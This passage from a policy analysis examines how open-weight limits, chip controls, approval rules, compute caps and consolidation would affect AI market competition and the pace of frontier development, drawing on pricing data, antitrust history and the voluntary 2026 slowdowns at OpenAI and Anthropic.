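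A domestic limit also fails if someone leaks the weights. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model only to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted them publicly. A model with 2.4 trillion parameters takes up about 1.2 terabytes at four bits per parameter, a common compressed format. A one-gigabit-per-second internet connection can send that abroad in less than three hours.

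Chips are much harder to move, and they give Washington some influence over what Chinese developers can publish next. Moonshot trains on rented machines, mostly abroad, so the November rule on overseas data centres affects it directly. The company usually leaves six months between major releases. One of the Reuters sources said the company expects that interval to stretch to 12 months or more if it loses all its foreign computing power, and estimated that Kimi K4 might not appear until mid-2027. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of Brookings said he expects the performance gap with leading American models to widen in the near term.

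A longer interval between Kimi releases could matter a good deal. Suppose each new Kimi model is four months behind the closed frontier when it appears, and the frontier moves steadily. If Moonshot releases a model every six months, the lag grows from four months to ten before the next release, and averages seven. If it releases one every 12 months, the lag grows to 16 months and averages ten. Defenders would gain about three months on average if Moonshot were the only developer publishing models, but they would gain less in practice because others would publish in the meantime.

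The gain may also be temporary. BIS can grant licences, Moonshot is looking for computing power in Europe, and Z.ai and DeepSeek are working with Huawei on systems that use its chips. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that 2027 would be critical for showing whether those systems can sustain long training runs. Chan thinks the shift could eventually make Chinese developers less vulnerable to foreign restrictions.

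Chip controls do much less to restrict the use of models that are already public, because the same 1.2-terabyte file would fit in the memory of about 15 H100s.

Finally, a government can apply limits to services. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether a government could implement it. The answer depends on who the ban targets. A government can stop its own agencies from buying a model and forbid companies to use it in their products, and most would obey because they have auditors and customers. This would be reasonably effective against censorship or insecure code in business software, but, like a hosting ban, it would not stop attackers who run a private copy.

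Brookings argues that bans also reduce domestic companies' incentive to innovate and invite other countries to retaliate. It cites American tariffs on Chinese electric cars as evidence.

Countries that depend on imported models have different worries. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* treats the Chinese draft as a matter of AI sovereignty, meaning a country's ability to run AI without another government's permission. A ministry that has Kimi K3 cannot count on getting Kimi K4, and K3 will fall further behind each month. The ministry's main alternative is a hosted American model, which Washington could halt as it halted Fable 5.

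Some of these countries may respond by supporting publishers of their own. Nvidia's Nemotron Coalition, announced in March 2026, includes Mistral of France and Sarvam of India and aims to develop open frontier models. Even an agreement between the United States and China would therefore not cover every publisher, though the others have much less compute. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which compares the rules in the EU, the United States, China and Britain, found no commonly adopted standard for when a developer should release an advanced model openly. It proposes tiers of release based on a risk assessment. If the main publishing countries adopted similar tiers, a developer refused permission to release a model in one country would find it harder to publish it in another.

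### What would favour each side

The lag in 2027 will be strong evidence of whether restrictions work. If open models fall a year or more behind on cyber tasks while Moonshot and Z.ai are short of foreign chips, controls on compute can give defenders useful time even though nobody can recall published weights. If the lag remains at four to seven months, supporters of open release will have good reason to argue that restrictions mainly burden the countries that impose them. Chan's preferred test is how well Chinese models perform when trained entirely on Chinese chips. A frontier-level model trained that way would remove most of Washington's influence.

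China's final catalogue matters almost as much. If China refused or long delayed approval of a dangerous open model, it would show that the largest publisher of open models is willing to limit releases, and an American limit would look far less futile. Routine approvals for models above the thresholds would support the view that an American limit is futile. So would clear evidence that users moved to Chinese models after an American developer stopped publishing, although companies usually stop for several reasons and the cause would be hard to isolate.

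Records of actual attacks could be more informative than benchmarks. CrowdStrike's report shows that hackers use open weights, but not whether they could have done the same damage with an older or hosted model. If investigators found that attacks regularly began within weeks of a new open release and relied on abilities no earlier open model had, delaying even one such release would be worthwhile.

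## Effects on competition and entry

Limits on open weights, approval requirements, halt orders and compute rules would all change who can compete in AI. The effects differ between the markets for training frontier models, hosting finished models for customers, and building products on them. A measure that helps newcomers in one market can hurt them in another. Free weights, for example, let a small company build a product without training its own model, but they also take customers from a new laboratory that has to sell its model to pay for the next one.

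Training is by far the hardest market to enter. Prospect's *AI’s railroad to corruption* estimates that the hardware and power for one frontier model cost hundreds of millions of dollars, if not billions. A company that hosts models can start by renting chips and downloading another developer's model, and a company that builds products on those models may need only an account with a host.

### Several sellers of the same model

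Suppose a host rents eight chips for $24 an hour and uses them to process 20 million tokens an hour with an open model. Its computing cost is $1.20 per million tokens. If it charges $3, another host can download the same weights, rent similar chips and charge $2.50. In theory, hosts keep undercutting each other until the price covers only the $1.20, their other costs and an ordinary profit. Nobody can undercut the developer of a closed model in this way, so its price depends on how good the rival models are and how easily customers can switch to them.

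In late November 2026, 24 companies sold access to Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.3 through 28 separate services. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* compares what customers pay for an average task from its Intelligence Index, a set of tests of office work, coding and science. Eleven of the services, including Z.ai's own at $5.01, cost between $4.92 and $5.10 per task. Nine cost less, down to $0.45, and eight cost more, up to $34.52. Four services cost less than half as much as Z.ai's. One of those four, Bitdeer AI's, charged $2.22 and finished a task in under seven minutes, while Z.ai's took about 25.

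These figures only partly support the theory that competition pushes prices down to the cost of computing. Customers can find lower prices, but the largest group of prices is close to the developer's own, which suggests that many hosts copy it. Prices for DeepSeek V4 Pro, another open model, show a similar pattern. According to DeepInfra (2026), which is itself a host, most of the eight companies selling that model in mid-November charged $3.96 per million output tokens, while DeepInfra charged $2.60. The hosts do not publish their costs, so outsiders cannot tell how much profit they make at these prices. Scarce chips are a likely reason for the clustering, because a host whose machines are already full gains nothing by charging less.

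The comparison with closed models is rougher. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) put the cost of an average task at $0.04 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which scored 44 on the index, and at $0.99 with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 55. A company running 100,000 such tasks a month would have paid about $4,000 for the open model and $99,000 for the closed one, though part of that difference reflects the closed model's higher quality. GLM-5.3's $5.01 is not comparable with these figures because Artificial Analysis' *Zai* gives that model's score on a later version of the index.

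Open models are not always cheap, though. Z.ai lists GLM-5.3 at $4.40 per million output tokens, about twice the median for large open models, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3*. Its licence also restricts some commercial use. A developer that publishes weights can still use the licence to limit who may host them, which would weaken the competition described above. Chinese developers do this less than American ones. According to the Manhattan Institute, 81% of Chinese releases with more than 20 billion parameters carry one of two very permissive licences, compared with 29% of American ones.

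### What a limit on release would remove

Under a limit on releasing weights, every host could keep selling the models it already has. But the next model would have one seller instead of 24, and the older models would put less pressure on its price as they fell behind. Specialist hosts would suffer most, because they have no closed model of their own to sell.

Many product companies and other businesses would also lose a supplier. Bloomberg Opinion's *Anthropics IPO Dreams May Be Eclipsed By the Cloud* (2026) cites a September survey of 200 companies in which open-weight models accounted for more than a third of AI token use, up from 23% a year earlier. The companies expected the share to reach 41% within another year.

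Prices would not necessarily jump, because closed developers also compete with each other. Persuasion's *An AI Crash Is a Real Possibility* reports discounts of up to 75% this summer. It interprets the price war as a bet that survivors will later dominate the market and collect monopoly profits. Open weights make that bet less attractive, since a survivor could not charge much for ordinary work that a free model does nearly as well.

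The net effect on new laboratories is a matter of conjecture. A limit on releasing weights would deprive them of weights to start from. Developers have made more than 151,000 models from Alibaba's Qwen family alone, by the Manhattan Institute's count, though most of those developers are not trying to reach the frontier. A laboratory that trains its own frontier model might welcome a limit, because free models take revenue it needs.

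Releasing model weights openly does little to change who owns compute. As Bloomberg Opinion points out, Amazon, Google and Microsoft can profit whether a customer uses Claude or a cheaper Chinese model. When competition removes most of the profit from selling models, compute owners may even gain, because customers use more computing when models cost less.

### Fixed costs and thresholds

Requiring approval before release imposes costs that hardly depend on a developer's size. Suppose that testing, audits and the staff to manage them cost any frontier developer $20 million a year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or $67.2 billion at an annual rate. The table compares Anthropic with two hypothetical developers.

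| Developer | Annual revenue | $20 million as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, at its third-quarter rate | $67.2 billion | 0.03% |
| Developer at the revenue threshold Anthropic has proposed | $500 million | 4% |
| New developer with few customers | $50 million | 40% |

Revenue is a poor measure of what a new laboratory can afford, because most of its money comes from investors. The $20 million audit equals 40% of the new developer's revenue, but only 2% of its research budget if it spends $1 billion a year on research. Waiting could cost it more than the audit, since during a 30-day review it would spend about $82 million on research while earning nothing from the new model. For serious challengers, a short and reliable deadline may therefore matter more than a cheap audit.

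Nobody has measured these effects for frontier models, but the EU's data-protection law, which took effect in 2018, provides some evidence. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel, 2022) examined 4.1 million apps in Google's store and found that the law led about a third of them to leave and cut the number of new ones by about half. This is only an analogy for AI, and some of the apps that left may have handled data badly. Because the data law applied to hobbyists as well as large companies, the findings are much stronger evidence against rules without a size threshold than against rules that begin at $500 million of revenue.

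The cost of reaching a compute threshold indicates which companies it affects. At an assumed rent of $3 an hour for an H100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed, a training run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $21 million, one of 10^26 about $210 million, and one of 10^27 about $2.1 billion. These figures leave out experiments and failed runs. The EU's threshold of 10^25 affects startups that have raised a fairly ordinary amount of venture capital, while California's threshold of 10^26 affects far fewer. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold will affect smaller companies every year.

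A threshold also gives companies a reason to stay just below it. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, found a cluster of French companies just below 50 employees, the size at which many extra labour duties begin. AI developers could train slightly smaller models to avoid a threshold, which would weaken competition at the frontier and might leave a dangerous model untested. Lawmakers could reduce this incentive by adding duties in steps, with a short safety test at the lower threshold and the full audit only for the largest developers.

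Approval might even help some newcomers. A hospital can't easily tell whether an unknown laboratory's model is safe, but it might buy one that had passed the same test as Claude. This is also conjecture, and approval would help in this way only if customers trusted the test and the government published the results.

### Early access for chosen partners

The American review framework lets selected partners use a model before the public does, so they can repair their defences. Some of these partners may also sell products. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) argue in *To Unleash AI Innovation, Stop Model Providers from Picking the Winners* that firms' ability to enter the applications market depends on who controls the infrastructure that applications need. Early access gives the government part of that control.

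If a laboratory releases a new model every four months and gives each one to its partners 30 days early, the partners have the newest model to themselves for about a quarter of the time. A partner that sells security software can finish and test a product before an equally good competitor has seen the model. The June exemption for Mythos 5 gave the organisations on its list a similar advantage while everyone else waited.

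No public evidence shows that a partner has used early access to win customers. But the government could prevent this fairly easily by publishing how it chooses partners and letting them use early access only to defend their own systems. Hospitals and electricity companies have little reason to object to such a limit, but security vendors do, because they sell the defence of other people's systems.

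### Foreign customers after the June shutdown

A halt order harms companies whose products rely on the model, but less so when close substitutes are available. In mid-June, while Fable 5 was unavailable, it scored 60 on the Artificial Analysis index. The best model still available was Claude Opus 4.8, also from Anthropic, which scored 56, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 55. Many customers could therefore switch to a slightly weaker model without changing supplier.

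Anthropic's sales do not show that large numbers of customers have left. Its third-quarter revenue was around 50% higher than in the second quarter, according to Bloomberg Opinion. Growth had slowed from 140% earlier in the year, but there are plausible causes other than customers leaving over government powers. Microsoft and Meta, for example, cut their internal use of Claude to save money. The revenue figure is not broken down by country, so it could hide losses abroad, and some foreign customers may switch suppliers only when their contracts end.

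Foreign governments' public reaction, including President Macron's warning at the G7 summit, was stronger than anything in these accounts. If it leads ministries to run open models on local machines, hosts outside the United States and developers such as Mistral should benefit. The GLM-5.3 prices are a faint sign of such demand. Scaleway, a French cloud provider, charged $2.52 per million tokens for the model, nearly three times Z.ai's price. Some customers may be paying extra for a European host, but the price list does not show how many customers Scaleway has.

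### Shared patents and a broken-up telephone company

The best evidence on compelled sharing and separation comes from AT&T's Bell System. Bell ran most American telephones, bought most of its equipment from its own manufacturer, Western Electric, and did its research at Bell Labs, where the transistor was invented. The US government sued in 1949 to separate Western Electric from Bell. Under the settlement of January 1956, Bell kept Western Electric but had to license all its existing patents, about 7,800, royalty-free.

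Watzinger, Fackler, Nagler and Schnitzer (2020), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, measured other companies' use of the technology by comparing later patents that cited Bell's with those that cited similar patents from other owners. In the first five years, other companies' inventions that built on Bell's patents increased by about 17% relative to the comparison group, and young and small companies accounted for most of the increase. There was no increase in telecommunications equipment, because Bell still bought from Western Electric and a newcomer with a better telephone switch had almost no other customers.

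Bell's local telephone companies became independent at the start of 1984, after another antitrust case, and no longer had a reason to prefer Western Electric's equipment. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) found that telecommunications patenting by American inventors rose by about 19% relative to a comparison group. Companies outside the old Bell System produced the increase. Bell's successors patented less than before, but produced no fewer of the most important inventions.

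The two studies are decent evidence that separation can succeed where sharing alone fails, because a dominant buyer or supplier can otherwise shut newcomers out. They also answer part of the objection that integrated companies invest more, since Bell's successors did cut back but outsiders more than made up for it. However, the studies count inventions, while the objection to separating clouds from laboratories is mainly about building data centres, and a 19% rise in patents is not evidence of how many a separated Google would build. Bell was also close to a monopoly, whereas several large companies now compete to rent out compute, so there is probably less foreclosure for separation to undo.

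Published weights resemble Bell's 1956 transistor patents much more closely than compelled access to compute does. A thousand companies could use the patents at the same time as Bell, so by sharing them Bell lost only its royalties and some of its lead over competitors. Any number of companies can likewise run copies of the same model once its weights are published. But if the government reserves 100,000 chips for newcomers, existing customers have 100,000 fewer until somebody builds more.

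### Network sharing and investment

Telephone networks are easier to share than chips but harder to share than patents. A line to a house can serve only one provider at a time, but rivals can share the buildings, ducts and exchanges around it. Many governments made the old monopolies lease parts of these networks to competitors, and economists have studied how this affected investment.

Grajek and Röller (2012), in *Regulation and Investment in Network Industries*, used data on more than 70 operators in 20 European countries over ten years. Stricter access rules were associated with lower investment by the former monopolies and by their individual competitors. This is the strongest evidence for the investment objection, but the effect is difficult to isolate because regulators may tighten access rules where a network is already large. Grajek and Röller tried to account for this and found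 signs that more investment by a former monopoly led to stricter rules later. An owner that expects this has good reason to build less.

The British experience is more favourable. In *Unbundling the Incumbent*, Nardotto, Valletti and Verboven (2015) studied local areas where rivals of BT, the former monopoly, could install their own equipment and take over its lines. Their entry increased the number of broadband subscribers only in the early years, but it kept improving the quality of service. The rivals invested in faster equipment because they controlled it, even though BT still owned the lines.

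A cloud regulator could apply this lesson by requiring providers to lease newcomers whole machines on long terms, so that they can improve the software and keep the benefit. A right to buy a few hours at a time would leave them with little to invest in. But BT had built most of its network decades earlier, while most AI data centres are new or under construction. The price a regulator set would therefore affect investment more than it did in BT's case, unless demand for compute stayed so strong that building remained profitable anyway.

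Access rights do not guarantee lasting competition. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 made American telephone companies open their networks to rivals. Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* concludes that financial and technological forces still favoured large companies, which could bundle services and use profits from one business to support another. Regulators spent much of their time settling disputes between companies, such as those over whether connection fees were fair. A cloud regulator would face similar disputes over who gets the newest chips.

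### Concentration without any rule

Compute might also end up with fewer owners if governments did nothing. Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission under President Obama, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that a bust like those of the railways could let the dominant companies absorb their rivals unless regulators act first.

*After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026) describes how such a bust might begin. Investors stop expecting good returns, and the big cloud companies halt construction, particularly of data centres they do not own. Smaller cloud companies, often heavily indebted, that rent capacity to them lose their main customers and fail. A company that still has cash then most likely buys their chips and buildings. Merger law would be a weaker check than usual, because a buyer can defend a purchase by showing that the target would otherwise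 fail and that no buyer less harmful to competition is available.

The historical support for this is a fairly good analogy. Kshirsagar, in *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, recounts that seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of American railway mileage by the early 1900s. He dates the consolidation from the panic of 1873, though many of the largest reorganisations followed the panic of 1893. The telecommunications industry also consolidated after 2000, when a handful of carriers bought much of what bankrupt competitors had built.

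Kshirsagar thinks an AI bust would be worse for newcomers than the railway and optical fibre busts were. Track and fibre lasted for decades, so later companies could use them cheaply, but he gives AI chips a useful life of only one to three years and expects a data centre full of two-year-old H100s to be nearly worthless. He also points out that a company selling access to a model can see which customers' products are succeeding and copy them, whereas railways could not see which farms were most profitable.

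He is probably right about training, where an old chip is a serious handicap, but too pessimistic about hosting. A single server with eight H100s has enough memory for a compressed copy of GLM-5.3, and a host that bought such servers cheaply could undercut companies with newer ones. The buildings and their grid connections would also keep much of their value. A bust could therefore make it easier to enter the hosting market just as frontier training became concentrated in fewer companies.

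It is uncertain whether a bust is coming. Ramzanali cites a J.P. Morgan estimate that the industry needs $650 billion of annual revenue to justify its planned investment, and contrasts it with the $17 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic together earned in 2025. That comparison is already out of date, since Anthropic's third-quarter revenue alone is equivalent to about a tenth of the $650 billion a year. Krugman, in *After the Bubble Bursts*, reports that the big cloud companies' shares have fallen 27% from their peak and that insurance against default on AI companies' bonds has become much more expensive. He does not claim that this is the turning point. If it is, the dominant companies may also lack the money to make the purchases that Wheeler's prediction depends on.

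Ramzanali wants Congress to turn stranded data centres into a public cloud. Their bankrupt owners would already be looking for a buyer, but the government would have to act before Amazon or Google did, and the chips would lose value while it decided who could use them.

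## Effects on the pace of frontier development

The same measures could change how fast the best models improve. Supporters of a cap on research compute want to slow that improvement. Governments pursuing security or competition might slow it by accident, and some measures could speed it up. The size of the effect depends on how compute contributes to better models.

### How compute becomes progress

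A developer can use extra compute to train a larger model, to run more experiments, or to run AI systems that do some of the research themselves. Most research compute goes to experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs took 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and that the other 90% went to training that did not directly produce a public model's weights.

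Successful experiments raise algorithmic efficiency, so a developer needs less training compute to reach a given level of capability. If efficiency triples in a year, a model that needed 30,000 chips last year needs 10,000 this year. According to Cunningham and colleagues' figures, the compute needed to match GPT-2 at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or by a factor of about 2.5 each year.

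For pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, other estimates range from 1.5 times a year for small models to three times. For the whole process, including later training, they range from 3.5 to ten times. The estimates vary so widely partly because outsiders know little about how much compute the leading models since 2024 have used.

Estimates of growth in compute depend on what is counted. Epoch AI has estimated that the compute used to train frontier models grows four to five times a year. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, that the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3 times a year. Training compute can grow faster than the stock of chips only while developers use a larger share of that stock or train for longer. Neither figure directly measures one laboratory's research compute, so threefold and fivefold annual growth are best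 treated as rough bounds.

### What a cut in research compute costs

In Dean and Larsen's example of a cap, capabilities research falls from 66% of a company's compute to 20%, a 3.3-fold reduction. If compute grows fivefold a year, it takes about 9 months to grow by a factor of 3.3 (log 3.3 / log 5 = 0.74 years). If it grows threefold a year, it takes about 13 months. The same method works for a gain in compute, such as from merging three equal laboratories.

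| Change in research compute | At fivefold growth | At 3.3-fold growth | At threefold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut from 66% to 20% (divided by 3.3) | 9 months lost | 12 months lost | 13 months lost |
| Three equal laboratories pooled (multiplied by 3) | 8 months gained | 11 months gained | 12 months gained |

The cut causes a one-time delay of 9 to 13 months in a company's research compute. If the research share stays at 20% and the company keeps adding chips at the old rate, its research compute then grows as fast as before. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it to work on alignment. If compute grows fivefold a year, a two-year delay would require cutting research compute by a factor of 25, to 2.6% of the company's total.

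These are months of compute growth, and the delay in capability could be quite different. For example, if a company divided its research compute as OpenAI did in 2024, the final training run would take 6.6% of its total compute and experiments 59.4%. Under a 20% cap, it could keep the final run at full size and cut experiments to 13.4%. The next model would arrive on time, but the company would have found fewer improvements to put in later models.

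If the company shrank the final run instead, better algorithms would make up for part of the loss. If compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, effective compute grows fifteenfold. A run 3.3 times too small would then set the model back by about five months rather than nine.

The company would also keep its researchers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If people account for a third of research effort and compute for the rest, the cap would reduce total effort by a factor of about 2.2. The number of staff at frontier laboratories has grown by a factor of roughly 2.5 a year, so with compute growing fivefold a year, total effort grows about fourfold a year. The cap would then eventually delay algorithmic progress by about seven months.

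That calculation assumes people can partly make up for missing compute. If researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish, the delay is closer to the full nine months. Two of Cunningham's co-authors, Whitfill and Wu, tried to measure this in 2025, but their results were inconclusive.

A cap could also raise revenue. In Dean and Larsen's example, the share of compute serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. If customers bought the added capacity, the company could spend the extra income on chips and recover some of the lost research compute.

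### Whether AI research sustains itself

AI systems now do part of AI research, so a better model can speed up work on its successor. Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly for this reason. In June, Sam Altman and OpenAI's chief researcher, Jakub Pachocki, predicted that within a few years "AI doing AI research" would determine the pace of progress, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*.

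Cunningham and colleagues ask whether this loop could sustain itself, meaning that capabilities would improve at an accelerating rate even if compute and staff stopped growing. They multiply three quantities:

- the return to research, or how fast algorithmic efficiency grows compared with research effort;
- how much a better model adds to research effort;
- how much better algorithms add to a model's capability.

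If the product is more than one, each improvement leads to a proportionally larger one and progress accelerates. They tentatively estimate that this happens if a one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate of that gain since coding agents appeared is 9%, so the loop does not yet sustain itself, but they think it is getting stronger.

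The estimate could be much too high or much too low. It relies on AI engineers' reports of their own speed, and the return to research is just as uncertain. If effort grows fourfold a year, an efficiency gain of 2.5 times a year implies a return of about 0.7, while a tenfold gain implies 1.7.

An acceleration might also be brief, because AI may improve only some parts of training. For example, if a training process spends 50 units of compute on each of two tasks and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, the total falls from 100 units to 55. Further work on that task can then save at most five more units. Cunningham and colleagues call these brief accelerations growth spurts.

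Their estimate is compatible with Amodei's account, since AI can speed up research while progress still depends on more chips and people. While that dependence lasts, limiting compute slows progress fairly reliably. Above the threshold, a laboratory could accelerate with a fixed number of chips, and a lead of a few months could widen by itself. Limits on using new models for research would then matter more than limits on hardware.

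### How each measure changes the pace

A 30-day review before release hardly slows the leading laboratory's research. The laboratory can use the new model internally and work on its successor during the review, so each model reaches the public a month late but the interval between models stays the same. The laboratory loses a month of sales. Companies that distil the model also start a month later, which slows them somewhat more than it slows the laboratory.

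A waiting period before a model may help to build its successor has a more direct effect. If a new model is three index points better than the old one and each point adds 9% to research productivity, researchers would be about 30% more productive with the new model. During a 90-day wait, they would do only as much work as they could do in about 70 days with the new model, a loss of about 20 days. At 15% per point, they would lose about 31 days. The rule therefore slows research more as the feedback loop strengthens, which is when its supporters most want research to slow.

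The effect of a short halt order on the pace of research is unknown. It could speed research up if the company moved compute from serving customers to research. Tom's Hardware's estimate puts serving customers at no more than 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026. If Anthropic had shut down its whole service and moved that compute to research, research's share would have risen from 66% to at most 93%, equivalent to about two and a half months of growth at a fivefold annual rate. During the June halt, Anthropic kept its other models running, so it had much less compute to move, and the order barred its foreign staff from using the two halted models. A long halt would almost certainly slow the company down by cutting the revenue that pays for chips. An order that also covered training and internal use would almost certainly slow it down too.

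A ban on open weights would slow developers who build on other people's models, and fewer companies could study or adapt each new model. Its effect on the pace of frontier development is unclear. The leading laboratories train their own models but can learn from published ones, and a ban would remove that source of ideas. It would also remove free competitors, which could give the leading laboratories more money for compute or less reason to hurry.

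Structural separation would probably slow growth in compute at first, because new compute would be harder to finance. If growth fell from fivefold to threefold for one year, laboratories would end that year with 40% less compute than they would otherwise have had, a delay of about four months at the old rate. Later, easier access to compute could bring in new laboratories with different ideas, as Bell's break-up encouraged outside inventors, so it is unknown whether separation would speed up or slow down frontier development in the long run.

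Of these powers, consolidation could most clearly speed up development. Pooling the compute of three equal laboratories gives the merged laboratory as much as one of them would have after 8 to 12 months of growth. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's share of the world's compute rises from 20% to 50%, which equals about seven months of growth at fivefold a year. Merging could also stop the laboratories from repeating each other's experiments. But they would lose time adapting software to different chips, and a single management might abandon an approach that a competitor would have made work.

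### The slowdowns of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily slowed parts of their work in 2026, which provides some evidence of the downsides of delay. OpenAI's 18 August post, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, attributes its slowdown to the attack on Hugging Face and to early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might cross the company's threshold for critical hacking ability.

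OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning as rapid AI progress raises safety, alignment* reported that the company's largest planned run of this kind was still on hold while smaller training runs continued. OpenAI later said it restarted the large run on 28 August. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) describes a pause in frontier training and a shift of resources towards safety, but OpenAI describes a narrower pause.

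Altman still expected new models soon and said the pause would affect later releases, according to a report from the Chinese business outlet Yicai (刘, 2026, *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*). That fits the pattern described above, in which lost research affects later models.

Yicai also reports that OpenAI estimated its new monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the model activity it monitors, though this varies considerably between tasks. If a laboratory needed the same extra compute for all its research, it could do about 17% less research with the same chips, which is equivalent to losing six weeks of growth at a fivefold annual rate. Permanent monitoring could therefore reduce research compute by roughly as much as a six-week delay.

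Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said a quarter of the company's production engineering projects had stopped while engineers worked on security. OpenAI also now writes a safety case, an explicit argument that a run is safe, before reinforcement learning that it expects to raise capabilities meaningfully. The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that Altman acknowledged in September that such measures have real costs and that pacing means going more slowly than possible, though not stopping.

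OpenAI paused again that month, this time stopping both training and evaluation of its most capable models. It later said the pause came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), which gives no figure for lost revenue or time.

On 30 November, Anthropic announced its own delay, moving the start of pretraining for its next frontier model back at least six weeks, from November to January. It said that no incident had prompted the decision. It had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work, and was now moving more than 100 others. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* that Amodei considers six weeks substantial when leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

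Anthropic will extend the delay if it is dissatisfied with its progress by January, according to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*. The company also postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited internal use of another during testing. It will also try a 14-day wait before newly trained models that advance its capabilities help to develop stronger ones. On the assumptions used earlier for the 90-day rule, a 14-day wait sets research back about three days per model.

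The six-week training delay may set Anthropic's technical progress back by less than six weeks, because smaller research projects are continuing and the January run could be larger. If a developer's compute grows fivefold a year, it rises by about 20% in six weeks. The delay could still be expensive. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $67.2 billion a year. If the new model would have raised that by 10%, a six-week delay would reduce revenue by about $780 million.

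These cases probably understate how much a compulsory delay would set companies back, because these companies chose when to slow down and which work to continue. Their reasons for slowing down are also hard for outsiders to check. Some of the online commenters Yicai quotes suspected that a laboratory could cite safety to hide a disappointing training run.

Both companies want rules that would apply to their rivals too. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), OpenAI says it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow similar standards, and argues that shared standards would stop cautious companies from falling behind. The claim is self-serving but plausible, because six weeks is a noticeable part of a company's lead in this industry.

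### Fewer competitors or a faster leader

People who think fewer developers would slow the race argue that developers rush because they fear being overtaken. A laboratory that spends six weeks on testing could lose a one-month lead over its rivals, but would keep most of an eight-month lead. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) modelled this problem in *Racing to the Precipice*, where each team can gain speed by neglecting safety, and found that additional teams can increase the danger.

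They also found that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other's capabilities. This complicates proposals that rely on disclosure. OpenAI, for example, plans to publish its models' progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Rivals could use this information to estimate how far ahead or behind they are. Publication would be less risky if a binding limit prevented rivals from speeding up in response.

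The opposite view is that a single leader with everyone's chips would go faster. It would have more compute for each experiment, and it would have no competitors whose accidents might make it reconsider its methods. A government that had merged the laboratories to beat China would also be unlikely to let it slow down. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says that competition "drives progress" and helps prevent a concentration of power. If so, removing competitors would slow development somewhat, though OpenAI has a stake in whether it is forced to merge.

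In his November essay, Amodei argues that a leading company can persuade others to copy its safety practices, but accepts that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic has handled this tension well overall, despite many mistakes. The blogger thezvi objects that Anthropic's pursuit of the lead makes others race towards superintelligence too, and that the company could promote good practices from second place. Amodei concedes that this would work to some extent, though less powerfully.

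The events of 2026 give each side some support. Two close competitors delayed work by weeks despite their rivalry, but neither has volunteered for close to the year or two that Amodei thinks would be valuable. Foreign competition would also remain after an American merger. Amodei puts Chinese models 6 to 12 months behind, so a cap that delayed American laboratories' compute growth by 9 to 13 months could erase much of the lead. The lead would shrink less if the cap delayed capability by less than it delayed compute, or if chip controls and having weaker American models to distil also slowed Chinese developers.

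A merger therefore allows the leading laboratory to develop AI faster, but whether it does so depends on who controls it and what limits it faces. If a government ordered the merged laboratory to outcompete China and set no limits on its research, frontier development would probably speed up.
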